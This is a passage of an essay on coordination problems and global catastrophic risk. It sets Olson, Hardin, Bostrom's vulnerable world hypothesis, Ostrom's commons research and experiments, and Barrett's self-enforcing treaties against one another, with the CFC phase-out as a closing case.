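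Markets can drive out firms that show restraint when competition is fierce and restraint is expensive. Olson points out that a firm in a competitive industry can't keep prices up by cutting its own output, because the price will fall just as far and the firm will have less to sell. Employers who pay more than their competitors often can't survive. A company that spends heavily on containing dangerous microbes might not survive either if its customers care only about price.

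Reckless firms usually also risk being ruined by accidents, but that risk is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes. A firm that runs a 1% risk of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. If it does, its savings on safety will look like good management all that time, and its rivals will be tempted to cut their own safety spending.

The pressure is much weaker on a firm with profits to spare, perhaps because it holds a patent or a long lead. It can reverse if buyers can recognise careful work and will pay for it, or if the law makes firms pay for the risks they create. Careful firms also have a reason to want a common rule before their competitors drive them out. Olson describes a similar motive in trade unions that have organised only part of an industry. They want every firm to pay union wages, since otherwise competitors with lower wages may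 put their members' employers out of business.

Scientists face a similar competition. Bostrom describes a scientific ethos in which researchers should reveal every discovery to the world as quickly as possible, and those who contribute more are considered better scientists. If hiring committees share this view, someone who declines a risky experiment will have less to show them. A rival may do the experiment, get the job and train the next group of students.

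But many scruples barely harm a scientist's career. A virologist who avoids one kind of experiment can usually find plenty of other work, so selection against scruples will be strong only where the dangerous work is the surest way to become prominent. Students also learn from laws, scandals and teachers who never became famous, and new students can bring scruples of their own. Hardin himself says education can counteract the tendency to do wrong, as long as each generation learns the lesson again.

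A profession can even make recklessness a disadvantage. Hobbes argues that a man who openly breaks his covenants can't count on any group to accept him for their common defence, except by mistake. Scientists could similarly refuse to fund, publish or work with colleagues who take unacceptable risks.

Unfortunately, groups often protect themselves by excluding scrupulous members. Hardin cites Frank Serpico, a New York police officer who spent four years trying to reform his corrupt branch from within, then took the story to the *New York Times*. His fellow officers regarded him as a traitor, and he was shot in the face in suspicious circumstances during a police raid. The members of a laboratory, who all share in its prestige, might also turn on someone who reports a danger.

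So conscience can eliminate itself in some markets and careers, but this is far from the general law Hardin took it to be. How much it matters also depends on the danger. An appeal to conscience that loses its force over twenty years may still be worth making if defences will be ready in five. But if a single reckless party can cause the catastrophe at once, the appeal may fail long before selection has much effect.

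### From the pasture to the world

Neither Hobbes nor Hardin concluded that the world needs a common ruler. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he thought that this posture protects their subjects' industry and so spares people the misery of life without any government. Hardin believed that a world state would be certain to break down, because groups hold together by competing with other groups and it would have no rivals. His prediction is speculation, since there has never been a world state to observe.

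Hobbes's reassurance depends on states being able to protect their people. A state can't do this if an enemy can safely destroy it in a surprise attack, or if a laboratory on another continent starts a pandemic. Bostrom is concerned with technologies that would put everyone in this position.

His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

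- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

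Bostrom calls the world "semi-anarchic" because anarchy is a matter of degree. Well-run states still fail to prevent some murders, and rival states do keep some agreements. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective policing, or build effective global governance. Halting all technological development would require an end to invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular technologies is more sensible. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier access to bombs. It also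 helps to develop defences before the dangers they protect against, but some weapons may always be much easier to build than the defences against them. As described earlier, a moderate change in people's motives would leave most of the risk in place.

In this survey of remedies, Bostrom dismisses added caution as "weak and limited", referring to an actor who decides alone to be more careful. If anyone can cause mass destruction, such caution does almost nothing, because the danger comes from people who want the disaster. It also does almost nothing when millions of people each add a little to the damage. If a few states have reason to strike first, one state's caution may not help much, since its rivals still have the weapon and a reason to use it. Caution is most useful against a hidden danger, but even then less careful parties may soon go ahead. A pause that every party agreed to and kept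 would be different, because it would already be a form of coordination.

This leaves policing and governance. Policing can't replace governance, because states are sometimes the problem. Even if every government could perfectly enforce any emissions limit it set, enough of them would still have to choose strict limits, and each would prefer to leave the cost to the others. A government's control over its own citizens does nothing to restrain it from launching a nuclear first strike, and may even make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks the overall effect could just as well be harmful.

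Governance may also be needed to make policing work. If one person could start a pandemic that would kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. The risk to other countries would be the same even if it refused for admirable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy.

Bostrom says the solution to the first-strike problem "becomes trivial" with effective global governance. The governing institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and it could send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It might keep some weapons of its own in case a state tried to break out of the arrangement.

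However, the solution is trivial only because "effective" already means that states would obey. The argument identifies what a remedy must be able to do, and gives good reasons to think that appeals and domestic policing can't do it. It doesn't show that anyone can build an institution that could, and Bostrom says little about the difficulties.

### Which capacity, and when

Bostrom argues for a capacity to reliably solve coordination problems so serious that failure would devastate civilisation, even when states have strong incentives to cheat or refuse to join. He lists preventing wars between great powers, suppressing races to build weapons of mass destruction, regulating the development and use of potentially catastrophic technologies, and managing the worst tragedies of the commons. The capacity need not make states cooperate on many other issues, so his argument does not directly support,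 say, a world trade regulator, unless that regulator would help with the gravest dangers.

The argument also does not require a world government, or even a legitimate authority. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. Bostrom does not recommend this. He observes in a note that such a power could act faster than a negotiated arrangement, but that a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist if any state were that strong. The example shows that his argument leaves largely open who should govern. It also shows that a narrow purpose can require enormous power, because whoever could disarm a great power could probably force it to do many other things.

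Bostrom's argument against waiting until a specific danger appears begins with the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and they could have greatly reduced it by giving up most of their weapons. They would also have saved a great deal of money. He estimates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

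Bostrom allows that a greater danger might produce a greater will to cooperate, but calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology could also give states stronger reasons to use it or to stay out of an agreement.

Even willing states need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and set it up. A few holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one of them agrees, another country may have changed its mind. The time between a danger becoming obvious and protection being needed could be very short. Bostrom says protection could even be needed before the danger is obvious, because people may deny the danger until it is too late, or experts may be unable to explain it without teaching others how to cause the disaster. He concludes that it would be a mistake to rely on improvised cooperation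 once the danger is in view.

This is a strong argument against waiting, but acting early is also difficult. States would have to give up some of their freedom before anyone has seen the danger, when they have the least reason to do so. Every state would benefit from the institution, so each would prefer that others bear the burden of creating it. By Olson's reasoning, a large group of states would not create it voluntarily.

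His history of trade unions suggests one way around this. Unorganised workers could not create a large union by making membership compulsory, because they had no organisation to enforce the rule. The first unions were small and local, and could form without compulsion. They could then make membership compulsory, which later helped large national unions to survive. A few powerful states might start in the same way, although compelling another great power would be far harder than keeping a non-member out of a shipyard.

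Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as better tracking of dangerous biological materials and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. These would protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily. He believes that a general ability to stabilise the world would require both stronger policing and stronger global governance. This gives us a reason to want both, and the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger that reason is. But he doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about their dangers, and warns readers not to infer from this that the dangers are slight.

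## The case for norms and self-made rules

Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, real ones usually talk to one another, watch their neighbours and punish those who take too much. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, built her answer to Hardin on this difference. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users have kept productive for centuries.

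Ostrom argues in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) that users of a shared resource can avoid ruining it, though they don't always succeed, and that an outside enforcer can make things worse. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to monitor what they now owned. In practice anyone could take what they liked, which was the situation Hardin had warned about.

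### A village in the Alps

Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people. Its families own their fields and gardens privately but share the summer pastures, the forests and the paths between them. Ostrom takes her account from the anthropologist Robert Netting, who found written records of land rights there going back to 1224. In 1483 the residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a house or field gained no right to the pasture, because the existing members decided whom to admit.

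A rule from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came largely from a family's own land, which the family couldn't easily expand, so the rule limited the size of each herd. A local official could fine people who exceeded their quota and keep half the money, which gave him a reason to look for violations. Netting found the villagers still enforcing the rule in the 1970s.

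Cheating is also hard to hide. Herdsmen look after all the cows together on the mountain, and someone has to count the animals as soon as they arrive, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. The villagers would need this count even if nobody broke the rule, so monitoring takes almost no extra work.

They handle timber just as carefully. The village forester marks the trees that are ready to cut, and teams of households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks. Because no team knows which stack it will get, none gains by making one better than the others.

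Törbel's land has stayed productive for centuries. Late marriage and emigration helped by limiting the number of people who depended on it. Overuse seems to be rare elsewhere in the Swiss Alps too. Where it occurred, either the limits on grazing were too loose or several villages shared one pasture without a common rule.

### Eight design principles

The rules in long-lived commons differ so much from place to place that Ostrom looked for broader features they had in common. She found eight, and explains how they work in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000):

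1. Everyone knows who may use the resource, and so whom to cooperate with.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can help to make and change the rules.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
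7. The government accepts the users' right to organise. If it doesn't, any disgruntled member can ask officials to overturn the rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones. Farmers on one irrigation channel may have their own rules, for example, while a wider body divides the water between channels.

The low first penalty is the most surprising of these, because it is often smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. Ostrom thinks it works mainly as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that the monitors are doing their job. People who break a rule by mistake or in a bad year can pay a token fine and keep their neighbours' trust. Those who keep breaking rules face heavier penalties and may eventually have to leave.

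Field comparisons give the principles some support. In a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, the economist Pranab Bardhan found that farmers maintained their canals less well where they thought a local elite had made the rules. But villages where people get on well may be better at both sharing power and repairing canals. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes, because the experimenter decides which groups may talk or punish.

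### Covenants with and without a sword

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim about covenants in experiments. Some groups could only talk, some could only punish, and others could talk once and then punish.

Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A token put into a private investment earned 5 cents. A token put into a shared fund earned 23 − *X*/4 cents, where *X* was the total number of tokens in the fund, so every extra token reduced the return on all the others.

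The group earns the most when the fund holds 36 tokens, each returning 14 cents. At that point, one more token earns its owner nearly 8 cents more than the private investment would, and costs the other seven players about 8 cents in total. Further tokens cost the others more than the owner gains, but self-interested players would keep adding them until the fund held 64 tokens, each returning only 7 cents.

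The table shows how much of the possible gain from the fund each group achieved. A figure below zero means the players would have done better to leave the fund alone.

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
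| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39%, but no improvement after costs | – |
| Talk once, then fine | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | – |
| Choose a joint plan and their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Offered that choice, but reached no agreement | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talk worked better than Hobbes would have expected, given that promises were not binding, players decided in private, and they learned only the group's total investment. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit with remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and the culprit often went back to the agreed amount. Talk worked less well when players had 25 tokens each and could gain more by cheating.

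Fines without communication failed. Players paid to punish those who took too much, but some also took revenge on players who had taken little, whom they suspected of imposing the earlier fines. Groups that chose their own fines did best, but only four of the six groups offered this choice reached an agreement, and those four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Later work casts more doubt on fines than on promises. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation or the yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better.

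How people learn to use penalties may explain part of this disagreement. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, had 72 groups of four students harvest on-screen tokens that multiplied but died out if the players took them all too soon. A player could pay 2 cents to take 4 cents from someone else. The experimenters fixed this price, but each group decided whether, when and how to punish. Half the groups also received guidance to discuss what penalties were for and to let both the punisher and the punished explain themselves.

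Some groups started with three rounds in which they could punish but not talk. Once they could talk, seven of the 12 groups with guidance agreed on a system of penalties, compared with one of the 13 without it. The groups with guidance then harvested a median of about 421 tokens a round, compared with 352 for the others. Groups that could not talk collected about 210, and a nearly ideal strategy yields about 548.

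Only about a third of the 72 groups set up any system of enforcement. Their median was 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. Groups whose members agreed to punish together did best, perhaps because, as one player pointed out, it is harder to retaliate against three people. Groups also kept up their restraint after the experimenters took away both talk and penalties. The evidence that guidance helped is fairly strong, because DeCaro and colleagues assigned it at random. But the guidance also included instructions to listen and be civil, so penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

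These experiments are good evidence for rules that users make and enforce, but much weaker evidence that urging restraint works. Fines change what people gain by breaking a rule. Even the players who could only talk exchanged promises, saw the total after every round and could complain when it was too high. People who read an open letter urging restraint usually face no fines, have exchanged no promises and can't check the total or complain to the others about it.

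They also don't show that any enforcement is better than none. Ostrom cites an experiment in rural Colombia in which an outside rule with imperfect enforcement produced less cooperation than just letting villagers talk. She suggests that weak outside enforcement may be the worst arrangement, because it discourages people from developing their own norms while leaving cheats a good chance of escaping. A global body with broad rules and few inspectors could have the same effect.

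### Holding back if others do

In experiments, many people are conditional cooperators, who hold back or contribute if they expect enough others to do the same. Most theories of free-riding assume instead that people care only about their own payoff. Ostrom describes a prisoner's dilemma in which 136 players ranked the possible outcomes. Forty percent preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, although exploitation paid them more, and another 27% were indifferent. A game whose monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be an assurance game for many of its players.

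Conditional cooperation is fragile. In experiments, people asked to contribute to a common fund typically give 40% to 60% of their money in the first round. Contributions then fall, and more than 70% of players give nothing in a round they know is the last. Ostrom explains that the least patient cooperators stop contributing when they notice free-riders, which disappoints the more patient ones. Bad experiences can also change what people want. After 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom had defected, only 19% of another group of 72 players still preferred mutual cooperation to exploitation.

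Among conditional cooperators, as in any assurance game, a public appeal can work by changing what people expect of one another. Suppose that 10 of the 100 parties from the earlier example always hold back. Another 50 will hold back if they expect at least 30 others to, and 20 more will if they expect at least 60 others to. The last 20 always act. If everyone expects only the first 10 to hold back, only those 10 will. Now suppose a public pledge convinces everyone that 30 parties will hold back. The group of 50 joins the first 10, and the resulting 60 are enough to bring in the next 20. The number of parties holding back rises from 10 to 80, and the chance of disaster falls from about 60% to 18%.

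An appeal for restraint works only if people believe others will hold back too, and it keeps working only if others do. A pledge from parties who already hold back publicly is more convincing than a general plea from a bystander. An appeal that emphasizes how many laboratories are ignoring the danger might backfire by persuading conditional cooperators that they are alone.

### Many centres of decision

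Ostrom's approach to larger problems is "polycentric": many decision-making centres overlap, and none is in charge of all the others. Ostrom argues that rules are too complex for anyone to know in advance which will work, so every policy is an experiment that may fail. Many local groups working in parallel can try more rules than one central planner. Larger bodies are still needed to settle conflicts between groups, pay for science, check how local systems are doing and regulate resources that are more global. Her approach therefore leaves room for global institutions alongside local ones.

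The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has some of this structure. Countries choose their own pledges and review their progress together, while cities, regions and businesses form coalitions alongside them. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show why many coalitions might do better than one. The parties in the model don't know how much their contributions achieve, so they copy whichever behaviour seems to bring the best results. In a single coalition, everyone gets the same benefit but only the contributors give anything up, so free-riding always looks better. With several coalitions, those with more contributors produce more, so the parties can begin to see that contributing has an effect.

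But the extra coalitions can sustain cooperation in this model only if a contributor already gets back more from its own contribution than it gives up. In the 100-party example, a party that holds back gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of only 1, so dividing the parties into smaller coalitions would not help.

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, makes a more historical argument in the essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Grace argues that societies quite often hold back technologies that promise profit or power, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, contrary to the common assumption that nobody can stop them. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, although the infection kills around half a million people a year. Grace finds the genetic modification of humans especially telling, because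 hardly any country pursues it even though it might make a country more competitive and there is no explicit coordination against it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

Grace's examples are good evidence that restraint is possible without a world authority. They offer less support for relying on appeals, because in many of them a national law or regulator imposed the restraint. We also can't learn how often restraint fails from a list of technologies that people held back. Biological weapons are on Grace's list, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to develop them after signing the treaty banning them. In most of these cases, the world can tolerate an exception, as it did when a few gene-edited babies were born, but the escape of one engineered virus might endanger it.

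### From the village to the world

Törbel differs from a global catastrophic risk in several ways. Its herdsmen themselves suffer when the pasture is overgrazed, so they have reason to make good rules. The staff of a dangerous laboratory could follow all eight principles among themselves and still endanger billions of people who had no say in the rules.

The people who pose a global risk may also be strangers to one another. Evolutionary models that Ostrom discusses suggest that trustworthy people do well if others can recognise them, but that only the selfish survive in the long run in a large population where nobody can tell who is trustworthy. Dangerous work can also be easy to hide, since a laboratory might grow a forbidden virus in secret in a way that a villager couldn't graze ten extra cows.

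Even a high rate of compliance may not be enough when a single violation can cause disaster. The players who had 10 tokens and could talk to each other broke their agreements only 5% of the time. That rate would be excellent for managing a shared pasture, but among 100 independent parties it would make at least one violation almost certain.

The most serious difference is that Ostrom's users can learn from failure, but nobody can correct the rules after a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. Players in her experiments who couldn't talk kept investing more until their returns collapsed, then cut back and started again. Villages had centuries to correct their rules. A low first penalty makes sense for them because one extra cow does little harm.

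Laboratories can enforce rules before a catastrophe happens, which partly answers this objection. A laboratory will usually break smaller rules before it causes a pandemic, perhaps by skipping an inspection or hiding a minor leak. Other laboratories can punish these offences lightly at first and more severely later, and can learn from accidents that did little harm. This works only for dangers that give some warning, so it would not stop a catastrophic experiment that had looked safe until then.

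Ostrom's signals of trustworthiness also don't have to be perfect. In the models, trustworthy people can remain a large share of the population if the signals are better than chance. Laboratories could get such signals about one another from visits, shared records and reports from former employees, even where nobody can watch every experiment.

The strongest reply is that the dangerous actors are sometimes few and known to one another. Only a handful of states have large nuclear arsenals, and only a small number of laboratories may be able to carry out a particular experiment. Such a group can be closer in size to the eight players in Ostrom's experiments than to a large population of strangers. Its members may meet regularly, depend on the same suppliers and care about their reputations. With three parties instead of 100, a 5% chance that each breaks its promise means only a 14% chance that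 at least one does.

That is still far too high for a risk to civilisation, and it applies to a single decision. If the three parties faced the same temptation ten times, the chance of at least one violation would be about 79%. Leaders might be more careful with a nuclear arsenal than students are with a few cents, but they may also have much more to gain by cheating. The group may grow too, because as a technology becomes cheaper, a few laboratories whose directors all know one another can become thousands, many unknown to the rest.

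## The case for treaties that enforce themselves

Villagers can often turn to the courts when their own penalties fail. Governments that want to restrain one another have no court that can make them comply, so their treaties have to work without one.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, accepts much of the case against exhortation and doesn't expect states to make major sacrifices just because they are asked to. But he doesn't conclude that they need a world government, because a treaty can change what each state gains by cheating or staying out. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party finds worth joining and keeping, with no higher authority to compel it. Such an agreement has to solve two problems that Barrett (2000) points out. No state has to sign a treaty, and a state that does sign may be able to break its promises with impunity.

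### Agreeing what not to do

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them, by what they require of states. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating a disease requires every country to take part, and slowing climate change depends on the sum of many countries' efforts. Barrett gives a separate chapter to "mutual restraint", where states provide the good by refraining from certain actions.

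Restraint is harder to secure than disease eradication. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett compares the incentives for each. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop paying for vaccination. Poor countries needed money and help, but nobody had to threaten them. With the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a country might prefer to keep using some even after every other country had banned them.

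The category works best when states agree about what is harmful. Barrett also applies it to human cloning and genetic enhancement, arguing that most people would benefit from a ban. In a review that shares the title of Barrett's book, *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Anomaly (2009) objects that many people have no informed opinion on these subjects, and that Barrett substitutes what he thinks people should want for what they do want. A treaty on dangerous research would face the same objection from any state that thought the research was worth the risk.

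### Why stable treaties tend to be small

Barrett's best-known result is discouraging. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two mathematical models to ask how much states can achieve when no third party enforces their promises. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, gives a simple version of the first model. It has three stages:

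1. Each state decides whether to join the treaty.
2. The members decide together whether to hold back.
3. Each outsider decides for itself.

We can solve it by working backward from the last stage. In the example of 100 parties, each dangerous act gains 10 for the party that takes it and causes every party an expected loss of 1. For simplicity, we assume that this loss stays the same however many others act. In the last stage, parties outside the treaty always act, because each gains 10 and loses only 1 by doing so. In the second stage, if all *k* members of a treaty hold back, each gives up 10 and avoids a loss of *k*. The members therefore hold back only if there are at least 11 of them.

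If the treaty has 12 members in the first stage and one leaves, the other 11 still find it worthwhile to hold back, so the state that left gains 10 and loses only 1. A treaty with 12 members will therefore shrink. But if one of 11 members leaves, the remaining ten no longer gain by holding back, so the treaty collapses and the state that left gains 10 but loses 11. The treaty therefore settles at 11 members, and the other 89 states carry on as before.

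Economists describe a self-enforcing treaty as stable in two ways. It is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016, *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*).

The stable treaty gets smaller as the danger gets worse. Here is the same calculation for acts that do less harm and more:

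| Loss each act causes each party | Members of the stable treaty | Gain if all 100 held back | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 | 11 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 39,000 | 3% |

The treaty's members can only threaten to stop holding back themselves. When each act does great harm, even a few members gain by holding back, so they will continue no matter who leaves. Other countries know this and can safely stay out. In both models in Barrett's 1994 paper, a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource.

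The exact number of members depends on the model. If the risks overlap, as in the original version of the example, the stable treaty has 25 members instead of 11. When Klepac and colleagues modelled 15 identical countries deciding how many children to vaccinate, the stable coalition had three members. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports that at most three countries join in a common type of climate model.

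Harstad also describes how treaties can grow. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon hesitate to invest in clean technology, because once they can cut emissions at lower cost, others will press them to cut more. A coalition with many members prefers a long agreement, which avoids this problem. If some countries stay out, it may prefer a short one, hoping they will join next time. Leaving can therefore bring back short agreements and the low investment that comes with them, which gives members more reason to stay.

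Some treaties do attract nearly every country. The economists Osmani and Tol note that the pessimistic theory cannot explain the high membership of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Membership was high partly because members had some other threat to make, and partly because the temptation to stay out was unusually weak.

### Retaliation and its limits

In the first model, states decide only once. If they decide repeatedly, each can make its future restraint depend on what the others have done.

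Take the earlier two-party prisoner's dilemma, in which the temptation payoff *T* is 4, the reward *R* is 0 and the punishment *P* is −2. Each party holds back until the other acts, and from then on it always acts. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

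δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Here the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 would gain 4 by cheating but expects later losses worth 18. For a party with a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses are worth only 2, so it cheats.

The threshold rises if cheating takes time to discover. Harstad observes that a country which breaks its promise can expect the others to keep theirs until they notice. If they need five rounds to notice, the party in this example must have a discount factor of at least 0.92. Reducing the temptation lowers the threshold, which would fall to 1/3 if a safer substitute cut *T* from 4 to 1. This is one reason Harstad thinks countries should sometimes invest more in clean technology than they otherwise would.

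The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A leader might value next year at 90% of this year, but if the chance of the game lasting that long is only 70%, the effective discount factor is 0.63, and the agreement fails. A catastrophe can remove the next round. A state can't retaliate if a surprise attack has destroyed its forces, and after a pandemic that wrecks civilisation, nobody would be left to punish the violator. Fear of the catastrophe might still restrain a party, but this is a different mechanism from retaliation.

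Threats to retaliate also become less credible as the group grows. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If one goes back to polluting, the other does better by polluting too, so the threat is credible. A group of 100 can't make the same threat credibly, because a cheat knows the others would be foolish to carry it out. If one party breaks the agreement while the other 99 keep it, each of the 99 expects to lose 1. If all 99 retaliated by resuming the restricted activity, each would expect to lose 90, even after counting its own gain.

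Governments behave much as this suggests. The other parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, went ahead after the United States declined to ratify it. Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, note that when the United States announced it would withdraw from the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly all the other countries said they would stick to it. That was good for the climate, but it meant that leaving brought no retaliation of this kind.

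When a treaty bans an act that endangers everyone, repeating that act is a poor way to punish a violation. Members need penalties for violators and non-members that don't add to the danger.

### How a penalty can tip the balance

Trade bans can give parties a reason to join. In the 100-party example, a party that joins the treaty loses 9 on balance, because it gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 1. Suppose every member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each member's ban makes an outsider lose 0.2. With 45 members, an outsider loses 9 from the bans, the same as it would lose by joining. With 46, it loses 9.2, so it does better to join. Each new member adds another 0.2 to the loss for those still outside, so they also have reason to join, until all 100 are members.

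Below that tipping point the same logic runs backwards. If there are only 20 members, an outsider loses 4 through the bans and saves 9 by staying out. Members have the same reason to leave, and the treaty falls apart. The ban has turned a dilemma into an assurance game, which has one good stable outcome and one bad one. (If the risks overlap, the tipping point is 48.)

A treaty can help states reach the good outcome by taking effect only after enough of them have ratified it. A state that signs early then risks nothing, because it owes nothing until enough others join, and at that point it is better off inside the treaty. Barrett often remarks that the international system is bad at enforcement, and Barrett (2016) adds that it is very good at coordination, which is what a treaty with a tipping point relies on.

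The rules on oil tankers worked in a similar way. An international agreement set a new technical standard for tankers, and coastal states had good reason to bar ships that did not meet it from their ports. As more ports barred these ships, building them made less sense. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives this agreement and the ozone treaty as examples of the same design.

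But a trade ban usually hurts both sides. If the member and the outsider each lose 0.2 when a trading link is broken, joining is less attractive while many countries remain outside, and the tipping point rises from 46 members to 73. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when both sides suffer equally, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore find it safer to stay out.

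Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. With 73 members and 27 outsiders, the ban lowers each member's payoff by 5.4. Each outsider that joins reduces every member's expected loss by 1, so members gain from the ban if it brings in at least five outsiders. If no outsiders join, the members only harm themselves. Enforcement also has its own free-rider problem, because each member would prefer that the others impose the ban.

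Barrett argues that a punishment must be severe enough to change a country's decision and credible, meaning that those who impose it are better off doing so than not. It is hard to meet both requirements because harsher punishments generally do more harm to those who impose them.

Sometimes, though, members would want the import ban anyway. If they stop making a product and outsiders don't, factories and customers may move abroad, which economists call leakage. The ban prevents this. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thinks the wish to prevent leakage made the ozone treaty's threat believable.

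A similar threat is less certain to work for dangerous research. Laboratories could refuse to share samples, equipment or publications with anyone outside an agreement. But if an outsider's risky work produced the only vaccine against a disease, a government that refused to buy it would be harming its own citizens. A penalty also has to persuade every party that could cause the disaster alone to join the agreement.

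### How the world gave up CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were drifting into the stratosphere and would destroy ozone there. CFCs were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

The first response was partly voluntary. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the company S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its own. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, and the European Community required a 30% cut. World production fell for several years.

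This was a success for public concern, but most aerosols were easy to give up because pump sprays and other propellants did the same job. Production rose again in the 1980s as industry found more uses for CFCs in foam, in cooling and in cleaning electronics. Appeals to consumers could do little about solvents they had never heard of. A country that restricted its own factories also could not be sure that other countries would do the same.

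In 1985 governments agreed on a convention that promised research and cooperation but set no limits. Two years later, in Montreal, they adopted a protocol that would halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out and added many other chemicals. Barrett picks out several features that made it work:

- It limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country can't meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals from abroad.
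- Poor countries have the same final targets as rich ones, with more time to reach them.
- The cuts are permanent, so companies had reason to invest in substitutes.
- Since 1990, rich countries have paid the extra costs that poor countries incur by complying. They had contributed 2.27 billion dollars to the fund by July 2007.
- Members may not trade with non-members in the banned substances or in products that contain them.

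Negotiators had also planned a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties dropped it after experts judged it impractical. They turned out not to need it, because according to Barrett, the threat of the main trade ban was enough and they never had to impose even that. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

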